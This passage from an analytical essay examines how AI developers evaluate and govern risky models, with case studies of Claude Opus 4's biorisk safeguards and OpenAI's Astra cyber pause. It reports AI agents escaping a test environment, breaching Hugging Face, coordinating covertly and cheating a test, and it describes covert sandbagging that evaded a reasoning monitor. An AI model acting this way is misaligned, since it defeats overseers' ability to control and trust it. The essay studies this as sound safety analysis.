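interactions. With $h = 100$ and a starting gap one thousandth of $\Delta$, this is about 1,000 interactions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely adds only about 330. Weather forecasts run into this limit, even though meteorologists understand the underlying physics well. Pacchiardi and colleagues think that learning AI systems could plausibly behave in the same way, because each update to their memory or weights is a complicated non-linear operation. Shao's service agent changed course after one refund, which is suggestive, but demonstrating this kind of sensitivity would take two nearly identical runs that drift apart.

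Second, a system may settle into one of several end states, or "attractors", depending on where it starts and what happens to it. CodeBot might become a cautious tutor at one company and a willing exploit writer at another. Memory makes this more likely, because an agent that acts on its old notes will tend to write new notes that agree with them. If all the sandbox runs settle into the same harmless state, testers learn nothing about the other states.

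If 300 independent sandbox runs all end well and are a fair sample of real use, then by the rule of three, up to 1% of real copies could still end badly. That would be 10,000 copies if a million users each have their own. The 1% doesn't cover attackers, who would look for the bad end state on purpose.

One pair of diverging runs is enough to show that a system is sensitive to small differences, and one bad run is enough to show that a bad end state exists. Showing that a system has neither problem requires a claim about every state it could reach, including states that never came up in the sandbox. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing systems for which such claims are easier to support. One option is an update rule that shrinks differences between copies instead of amplifying them. This would make forecasts much easier, but the effects of any particular experience would also fade,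 which defeats part of the purpose of learning. Developers could also stop a system from learning once it reaches the limit of reliable prediction.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also answer several objections. Output filters will still catch clearly harmful text, they argue, but may miss new abilities or notice them too late, especially since developers tune the filters to the version they release. They add that fine-tuning and red-teaming, which evaluators already use to explore a model's possible behaviours, don't use information about how a particular copy is learning. Researchers in traditional online learning do test after every step, but their systems learn a few well-defined tasks, while a general assistant learns something different from each user. Users can already build agents that no evaluator tested before release, but these agents learn too, so Pacchiardi and colleagues see this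 as a further reason to study trajectories.

The hardest objection is that no general-purpose learning system can avoid both sensitivity and multiple end states. Pacchiardi and colleagues say only experiments can settle this. That is fair as a research plan, but a regulator has to decide what to allow before the experiments are finished. If the burden of proof is on the developer, a system should not be learning without limits in public when nobody can describe its possible end states.

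### The FDA's change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for approving changes in advance, though for much narrower products. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before it significantly modifies a medical device, which is a poor fit for software that improves with data. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews a set of future changes together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) notes that these plans are particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve over time.

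The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- the methods the manufacturer will use to develop, validate and introduce them;
- an assessment of the modifications' impact.

The FDA was already accepting such plans before it finalised the guidance. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, along with a plan for future changes. In a hypothetical plan for this kind of software, with invented numbers, the manufacturer first describes the change it wants to make, which is to retrain the software on more scans so that it works better with new ultrasound machines. In the second part, it promises to test the old and new versions on the same 500 patients and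 to release the new one only if cardiologists can use at least 95% of the images and no standard view of the heart has got worse. In the third part, it explains that the main risk is a poor image that hides a problem, and that it will check results separately for the patients who are hardest to scan. The manufacturer can release a new version if it passes; otherwise, patients keep the old one.

The software's narrow purpose makes it possible to list the changes in advance. Because the outcome is measurable, the FDA can agree to a test before anyone has built the updated version. The test is whether a cardiologist can use the image, and that stays the same after every update. Improvement is also safe. Software that gets better at producing heart images won't learn to do anything else, so the tests only have to look for decline. With a general-purpose model, an improvement may itself be dangerous.

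Under the plan, the manufacturer must supply the evidence, the FDA judges whether it gives "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, and the authorisation covers only changes that follow the plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that some modifications still require a new submission.

### What carries over to general models

CodeBot's developer could also write a plan, which might list learning about new programming libraries and adopting each team's conventions. But a list of intended changes would not include the hacking skill that CodeBot also picked up. Training a general model for one purpose often has unrelated effects. In one case cited by Pacchiardi and colleagues, rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often. A plan for a general model would therefore have to limit unintended changes as well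 as those on the list.

Barez suggests drift limits, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested and trigger a new evaluation if it moved too far. Choosing that distance is difficult because nobody can convert a change in the weights, which is easy to calculate, into a change in hacking ability. Behaviour is a better measure, though it takes more work to measure. CodeBot's limits might be a rise of three percentage points in its hacking score and a fall of one point in its refusal rate. Evaluators would need about 1,800 independent prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 99% to 98%. With automatic grading, that is feasible for one shared model but probably not for a million personal copies.

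Gated updates release a new version only if it passes a test. Cursor's checks are a gate of this kind, and at one version every five hours, about 880 versions could pass in six months. If the gate compared each version only with the previous one and allowed the refusal rate to fall by a tenth of a percentage point each time, the rate could fall by 88 points without any version failing. The gate therefore has to compare each version with the one that evaluators originally certified. *Thomson* (2026) likewise argues that evaluating an updated model requires establishing what changed from its starting version, which takes a broad set of tests. For self-driving software, *ContinualDrive* (2026) scores updates against the version already in use and counts the individual cases that got worse, which an average score could hide.

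A gate for CodeBot would also have to detect both losses and gains in ability. Regression tests detect only losses, so a version that had become much better at hacking would pass them. The developer would need to add tests that a version fails if it scores too high.

Errors also accumulate over many updates. If one update in 100 is dangerous and the gate misses 5% of the dangerous ones, the chance that at least one gets through in 880 updates is about 36%. Chan warns that models may adapt to repeated evaluations, which would make this worse. The developer should reserve some tests for occasional audits and not use them in the gate.

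A very strict gate can also block useful updates. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) points out that a gate that accepts no updates will have a perfect safety record, but the system will learn nothing. It recommends also measuring how many useful updates the gate rejects. A company that knew this number could set a strict limit deliberately, instead of quietly loosening the gate when progress stalls.

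Rollback means returning to an earlier state when something goes wrong. For stored memory, this can be as simple as deleting a few entries. For weights, the developer must have kept the earlier version, and restoring it also discards everything useful the system has learned since. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose automatic circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer predict how a system will develop. Rollback shortens the time a dangerous version is in use, but it can't take back the help an attacker has already received, so it can supplement the gate but not replace it.

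The developer needs update logs that record what the system learned, when and from which interactions, to know how far to roll back. Barez wants regulators to make these logs mandatory. They are much more informative when the system stores what it learns as text, because a person or a filter can read it. When learning changes the weights, a log can list the training data. But Shao's self-trained models became less safe after training on data with nothing explicitly harmful in it, so reading such a list might not have helped. Detailed logs would also contain users' private code, which would need protection.

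These measures are practical today for systems that learn through readable memory, and for weight updates that a developer releases in batches. No one has shown how to run the tests often enough for a model whose weights change separately for every user. The most useful rule to borrow here is the FDA's default that a change the plan does not cover needs a new authorisation. CodeBot could still learn under such a rule by storing each team's conventions in files that the team can read and delete. The developer would update its weights in batches and test each batch to compare its hacking ability with that of the version evaluators certified.

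## Claude Opus 4: treating an unresolved doubt as danger

In May 2025 Anthropic applied a default much like the FDA's to Claude Opus 4. It had not found that the model had crossed a threshold for biological weapons, but it could not clearly rule that out, so it released the model with the safeguards that crossing the threshold would have required. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the threshold as the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

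The new safeguards included separate language models that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find prompts that got past these filters, and made the model's weights harder to steal. It had started preparing after its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it expected the next one to come close to the threshold.

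### What the tests found

The test closest to real misuse measured "uplift", or how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Anthropic reports in its system card, the document describing the model's testing, that groups of eight to ten novices had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and 5 times or more would add significant risk.

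Opus 4 was therefore on the acceptable side of the line, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the threshold. That was right, given how small the groups were. Each of the two averages had a margin of ±13 points. If that is the spread between individual participants, the true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7 to 3.7. If it is the standard error of the average, the range includes 5.

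The limits are also hard to interpret. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, could not tell where the limits came from. They point out that the upper limit, five times the control group's score, would be 125%, so no model could have reached it if 100% is the maximum.

The table compares Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model that Anthropic assessed at the same time and released without the stronger safeguards.

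| Test | Level set by Anthropic | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with novices | 2.8 or less is acceptable, 5 or more a significant risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
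| Questions on biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| DNA designs | A working design that also evades screening | Never both | Never both |
| Laboratory skills | Human level on all four parts | Three of four | Close |

Taken literally, these levels lead to contradictory conclusions. Opus 4 passed the planning trial, but on one virology task it scored above the level meant to rule the danger in. That score counts the best of five attempts, and a novice might not know which attempt was best. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model over three days and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, along with critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant in the planning trial also made critical errors.

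Sonnet 4 also scored between the two levels on both virology tasks, but Anthropic cleared it because its other results were closer to those of the older model. Anthropic made the final decision in both cases by judging the evidence as a whole, and it had to decide how much doubt was enough to treat a model as dangerous.

### OpenAI's version of the rule

In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. It classified the model as "High", the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, although the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

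The test results were mixed too. On ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 averaged 1.5. It did no better than o3 on a set of hard virology questions. Seven outside experts found that it could reduce days of research to minutes but still gave wrong details that could delay a semi-experienced attacker by months.

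OpenAI's main reason was that its previous models had already been close to High, and a series of improvements that each look minor can carry a model over the threshold. This reasoning avoids the mistake of a CodeBot gate that compares each version only with the one before. OpenAI later classified its GPT-5 reasoning model the same way. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards for ChatGPT agent included refusing requests that might be meant to help produce a bioweapon and flagging potentially unsafe ones for expert review. *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards* criticises OpenAI for not stating whether it had also put in place the security controls that a High classification calls for.

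Both companies treated a model as having a dangerous capability if testing could not rule it out. Anthropic had written this rule into its policy, which it says requires the stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, or when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the model is safe, and a developer gains nothing from an inconclusive test.

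The rule was fairly easy to follow in these two cases because the safeguards were ready, they blocked only a narrow class of requests, and both products still went on sale. In the formula $p < H/(H+D)$, the loss $H$ from wrongly restricting a harmless model was small, so even a small probability of danger justified the restriction. The rule is much harder to follow when the required response is to stop, as OpenAI found with Astra.

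Anthropic called its decision provisional and said it might remove the safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 did not need them. By February 2026 it was also applying them to four newer models, including its two most capable.

### Why passing a test proves so little

Developers built many of these tests to rule out dangerous capabilities. A model that can't answer questions about virology is unlikely to be much help in making a virus, but one that can might still be useless to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Ho and Berg therefore describe poor results on such tests as a good sign and strong results as highly ambiguous.

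Invented numbers can show how much more a failure reveals than a pass. Suppose that 95% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones pass a test. A failure divides the odds that a model is dangerous by 12, but a pass multiplies them by only about 2.4. Someone who started at 50% would go down to 8% after a failure and up to 70% after a pass. Once nearly all new models pass, including the harmless ones, a pass provides almost no information.

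Researchers call a test "saturated" when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. The virology questions with images were already saturated before Opus 4, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the experts. The same happened to a programming task meant to rule out the ability to do software work that takes two to eight hours. Anthropic had set the limit at success in 20% of trials. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 (33%), and the company declared the task no longer valid for ruling anything out.

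Models also catch up with new tests quickly. LAB-Bench, a set of laboratory questions, came out in July 2024. By September, an OpenAI model had scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. In the same article, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that arguments that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities would fail within a year, which was about right for biology at Anthropic and OpenAI.

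### The case for harder tests

Some researchers want evaluators to work backwards from a test that would convince a sceptic, instead of making tests gradually harder. In their example, non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half of them have an AI mentor and half have only the internet. Each participant gets $50,000, a garage-style laboratory and about three months, and has to buy the equipment and learn the techniques alone. If many more people succeeded with the AI than without it, it would be hard to dismiss the danger by saying that the AI provides only book knowledge. Agreeing on such a test in advance would also make it harder for a company to find new reasons for doubt after a bad result.

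This would be far better evidence than a written plan, but it would be slow and expensive. If 2% of participants succeeded with the internet alone and 10% succeeded with the AI, the trial would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $50,000 per person, that would cost about $14 million. The developer would probably have released a newer model by the time the results were in. Even small written trials were rare in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for six other developers.

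The results could also be hard to interpret. Ho and Berg warn that a trial could overstate the danger if the task is too easy or the organisers provide a laboratory that a real attacker would struggle to get. It could understate the danger if real attackers are more determined than the participants or spend more time. People would disagree about whether a 5% success rate is alarming. And if both groups did well, the trial would show that the weapon is easier to make than experts thought, but not that the AI helped.

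Ho and Berg suggest running such trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every model, which seems the best compromise. The trials would not rule out danger from any particular release, but they would show what a given score on the cheap tests means in practice. Ho and Berg think Anthropic, without such results, was largely justified in its decision on Opus 4.

### What replaces saturated tests

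Anthropic has had to rely on other evidence to assess whether its models can automate AI research. It worries about this ability because it could speed up progress in every other dangerous field. The table shows how the evidence changed between the Opus 4 system card and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026).

| Evidence | Opus 4, May 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems solved | 16.6 of 42 | 21.2 of 45 |
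| Improving machine-learning code | Mostly below the limits | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Small research projects (a score below 0.6 rules out) | 0.355 | 0.613 |
| Staff who thought it could replace a junior researcher | 0 of 4 | 0 of 16 |

Although Opus 4.6 had passed the research test meant to rule the threshold out, Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold and that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Anthropic's main remaining evidence was the survey. Staff reported that the model couldn't manage a vague task lasting a week and lacked the context to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

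METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines this survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest probability staff could choose was "under 50%", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. A 50% limit is far too loose for a mistake this serious, and METR recommends adding an option for less than 1%.

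Five of the 16 respondents first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not contact the people whose answers implied a low risk. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but following up only on the higher answers can only lower the result. Anthropic also told staff in the survey's introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached the threshold.

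Because of its randomised trials with software developers, METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. I also see a conflict of interest that better wording cannot remove, because the staff work for a company that would face extra obligations if they said yes.

METR (2026) still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, although it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. What persuaded METR was its own testing, and the fact that the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a major field of research. That is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but it arrived only after the release and could not have justified it. (Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it neither did so nor removed anything.)

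METR's most important objection is that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers. If AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. Anthropic describes something close to this in its own work. Its essay on AI that helps build its successors reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but remains much weaker at choosing goals. A survey on whether AI can replace a junior researcher could therefore keep producing reassuring results while research accelerated.

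Later assessments in 2026 relied on a wider range of evidence. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a shift from passing or failing thresholds towards overall judgements of risk. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic collected examples from 886 internal uses in which the model fell short of its human researchers. It also compared the model's jump in overall capability with its predecessor's and found them similar. The examples are better evidence than a poll because outsiders can examine them if the company publishes them. They show that the model is unreliable at some tasks, but they don't measure how much it speeds up the others.

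Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on the model being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. This comparison is reasonable and saves work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

By August, Anthropic was also assessing an unreleased system called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that the company added to its products, and that Anthropic judged that this had made its research significantly faster, but not yet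 twice as fast.

Productivity is the most direct evidence of the three, since acceleration is the danger and the measure cannot saturate. It also arrives last, because it shows a speed-up only after it has happened. Nobody can observe the same company working without AI, so the estimate depends heavily on judgement. A company that is "not yet twice as fast" could be working at 1.1 times its old speed or at 1.9 times, and only the first leaves much margin before the next report. METR suggests tracking earlier signs, such as how quickly algorithms become more efficient and how much the company spends on each input to research.

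The Next Web reports that Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that its models may give such attackers significant uplift, but concluded that they do not meet the new threshold. The new wording is more specific, which may make it easier to test. But under the old wording, the rule that Anthropic applied to Opus 4 would have treated these models as meeting the threshold. A company that rewrites a threshold could report its results under both versions, so that outsiders can tell whether a different result comes from the model or from the new definition.

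## Astra: a pause because a capability could not be ruled out

In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold, as Anthropic could not with Claude Opus 4. But OpenAI's model, Astra, was still in development, and the company's policy called for halting development at that threshold. OpenAI stopped part of the work, restarted a large training run three weeks after announcing its doubt, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra six days after the restart.

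### The Critical threshold

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels of cyber ability. A model at the High level makes existing kinds of attack easier to carry out on a large scale. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, which means it can do at least one of two things:

- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, using tools but no human help;
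- devise and carry out a complete, novel attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

A "zero-day" is a software flaw that the maintainers don't know about. OpenAI wrote the framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it lists its own infrastructure among a Critical model's possible targets. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards throughout the development of such a model, even if it never plans to release the model.

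The framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is less strict than it sounds, because specifying safeguards takes much less time than building them. A separate rule requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

OpenAI had no explicit rule like Anthropic's for a model that might or might not be Critical. Under its framework, staff were to start working on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross the threshold, and any model forecast to become Critical required additional safeguards. The company had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on August 18, eleven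 days after announcing its doubt about Astra.

### The breach in July

Part of the pause had a different cause. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were not running on Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the first related activity to May, the start of the main attack to July 8 and its peak to July 11–13.

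OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour on its premises for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe agents that coordinated for days on an unauthorised message board. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents did this, although they were supposed to work separately. They developed a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

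The investigation was only partly independent, because OpenAI defined the period it covered, could redact the report and commented on the draft. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, adds that checking OpenAI's account of the incident was outside the investigation's scope. The investigation is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had fixed its test environments.

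After the breach, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from doing any work in its research clusters that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks) on the latest models it meant to release. This pause covered some of Astra's training. In August, OpenAI attributed the pause to both the breach and the early evidence about Astra, but its September account describes it as a response to the breach.

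| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases the first model that it treats as High in cybersecurity |
| July 7–13 | The Hugging Face incident, followed by the two-week training pause |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical, and pauses Astra work that falls short of new security controls |
| August 18 | OpenAI reports the two-week pause; its largest planned run and many Astra workloads are still on hold |
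| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| September 1 | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |

### From a doubt to a finding

OpenAI based its August 7 announcement on little evidence and published none of the test scores. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that OpenAI had run tests over the previous few days, consulted experts and reached its conclusion the night before. The company promised to involve government agencies and safety organisations in further testing.

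By September OpenAI had much more evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. The outside evidence on hacking came from Irregular, a security company that tested both models. The table combines OpenAI's results with Irregular's.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: working out what compiled programs do, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
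| OpenAI: breaking software of the kinds used in its internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Irregular: attacks on real software and devices | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular: long attacks with several stages, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Irregular: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. OpenAI suspects this score is too high, because Astra's training data included information about old flaws. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different one it had learned about in training. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it also found and exploited two zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's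 developer.

The most convincing evidence came from two longer trials in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra got a goal, the target's source code, standard tools and up to 64 copies of itself to help. In the first trial, it compromised a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version. In the second trial, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

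These trials are less conclusive than OpenAI's announcement suggests. The definition's first condition refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI described successes against two. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Neither model solved any of Irregular's seven hardest challenges, and Irregular's own browser test ran with one of the main protections switched off.

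The failures Irregular recorded are weak evidence against the finding, though. By the calculation behind the rule of three, seven failures in seven attempts are consistent with a success rate as high as 35%, even if the seven are a fair sample of such targets. The difficulty ratings are also a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for models. Sol solved 14% of the challenges that Irregular rated easy, 15% of those it rated medium and 17% of those it rated hard. OpenAI may also have elicited more of the model's capability, since its trials ran for many hours with dozens of copies working together.

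The browser trial comes close to meeting the second condition, because Astra worked out a complete attack when given only a goal, though in a laboratory rather than against a live organisation. OpenAI therefore had to decide how far two successes generalise. Calling the model Critical was cautious and costly for the company, so there is little reason to suspect bias towards that rating.

Deliberate underperformance could undermine OpenAI's judgments that Astra fell short of certain thresholds. It can't undermine a finding of this kind, because a model can't fake a working attack. The system card places Astra below High for AI self-improvement, partly because the model scored 78%, below the company's alert level, on a test of fixing bugs in OpenAI's research experiments. In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it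 was doing so. A monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it sandbagged the self-improvement tests, but it makes a low score from Astra weaker evidence of inability than the same score from Sol.

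### Six months from High to Critical

OpenAI released its first High model in February and by early August could not rule out Critical. A company that tested every six months could have found one level at the first test and the next level at the second, with no warning in between.

The speed is hard to measure more precisely because the two tests OpenAI had used to recognise High models were saturated, so it retired them. The best available comparison is with Sol, and it shows uneven progress. Astra broke ten times as many of the 22 internal-style targets as Sol and solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's real-world challenges, but was no better at evasion. Irregular also estimated that each success with Astra cost about a third as much as with Sol, assuming the same price per token, so an attacker with a fixed budget would gain more than the success rates suggest.

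OpenAI has not published Astra's scores at successive points in its training. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model improved suddenly during a single run or steadily, in which case an early alert score might have given weeks of warning. They also can't tell how much of the change from doubt in August to a finding in September came from better testing and how much from further training.

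### What governed the restart

OpenAI never halted all work on Astra. On August 7, when it could not rule out a dangerous capability, it stopped only the activities that didn't meet its new controls. By the time it announced a finding on September 1, it had also judged its safeguards sufficient. This approach is defensible under the framework because the controls OpenAI listed on August 7 could count as specified safeguards. Under Anthropic's rule, the doubt alone would have triggered a halt, but that halt could have been just as short if listing controls were enough to end it.

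On August 18, OpenAI published its conditions for the large run in general terms. It wanted to train and test on a smaller scale first to see how the models behaved, check that the safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model acts as its developers intend. It was also raising its security requirements for all such work. OpenAI said the restart on August 28 came "after the new safety and security requirements were put in place".

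| Condition | What OpenAI reported | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Better isolation from the internet and other internal systems | In place for the large run; some smaller experimental runs still on hold | Whether anyone outside the company checked |
| Wider monitoring | Covers all training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and all Astra use with tools | How many dangerous actions the monitors may miss |
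| Smaller runs first | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls | Which results would have kept the large run on hold |
| More evidence of alignment | Astra never attacked decoy systems; Sol tried to in 56% of tests | What score was required |

The security conditions are the most concrete. OpenAI designed the new network controls so that a single compromised program would not be enough to reach the internet. Someone outside the company could test that claim, but OpenAI mentioned no such test when it announced the restart.

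One weakness before the breach was that OpenAI had concentrated monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest and had not applied it to every run with tools. The new system checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. The combined hour is short compared with the days that the July attack lasted, but it begins only when the system flags something.

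Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. AISI found that it could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes without writing down any reasoning, compared with less than 4 minutes for Sol. It was also much better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. AISI had limited time and did not finish testing Astra as an agent, so it drew no conclusion about whether Astra could evade monitors in practice. OpenAI's own experiments are more reassuring about monitors that see actions as well as reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy, a monitor of this kind caught every successful attack, even after OpenAI had told Astra to hide what it was doing. In some other sabotage tests, however, Astra got past the internal monitors.

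The evidence of alignment has a different weakness. OpenAI built the decoy test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Astra never did, which is a real improvement on Sol, which did so 56% of the time. But on September 9, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. In a simulation of coding work inside the company, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected it was being tested in about 9% of tasks, compared with under 3% for Sol.

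OpenAI had held back the large run because it would produce future versions of Astra, but the decoy results cover only the version that already existed. They justify starting the run only if OpenAI also keeps testing the model as it trains and has decided in advance what would make it stop again. OpenAI has published the monitoring requirement and a general promise of "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training", but no stopping rule.

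Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, makes a recommendation, top management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. For Astra's release, the group worked from an internal report, and OpenAI published a long summary that leaves out details attackers could use. Several outside organisations also tested the model or its protections against misuse. OpenAI published only a few sentences about restarting the large training run. Readers can therefore examine much of the case for releasing Astra to customers but very little of the case for training its successor, even though the Critical level exists because development can be dangerous without a release.

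### In time, or too late?

*OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) gives two readings of the August announcement. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution". Constantin pointed out that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, and asked whether the company had caught the problem in time.

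There is a good case that the framework worked. OpenAI had described this level of ability in advance, recognised that the model might have it before any customer could use the model, and announced this the next day without waiting for proof. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk, and that it told the White House voluntarily. Anthropic had withdrawn its own commitment to pause in February, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others went on. OpenAI reported that its caution brought great cost and delays to its research, and it estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the models it watches.

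The release protections also gave most of the public a model far less useful for attacks than the one inside the company. With the standard safeguards on, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, which is a working demonstration that a flaw is dangerous. For approved defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. OpenAI opened advanced cyber work to a small group of testers first and planned to expand access through that programme. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) could therefore describe Astra as both its first Critical model and the most capable it had ever broadly released.

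None of this protected anyone before August 7. OpenAI's tests showed that the model already had much of its ability, and staff were already using it. OpenAI did not require monitoring for all Astra use with tools until after that date. If a developer tests a model every four weeks during training, and a dangerous ability is equally likely to appear at any point between tests, the ability will exist for an average of two weeks before the next test starts. OpenAI has not published the interval it used for Astra.

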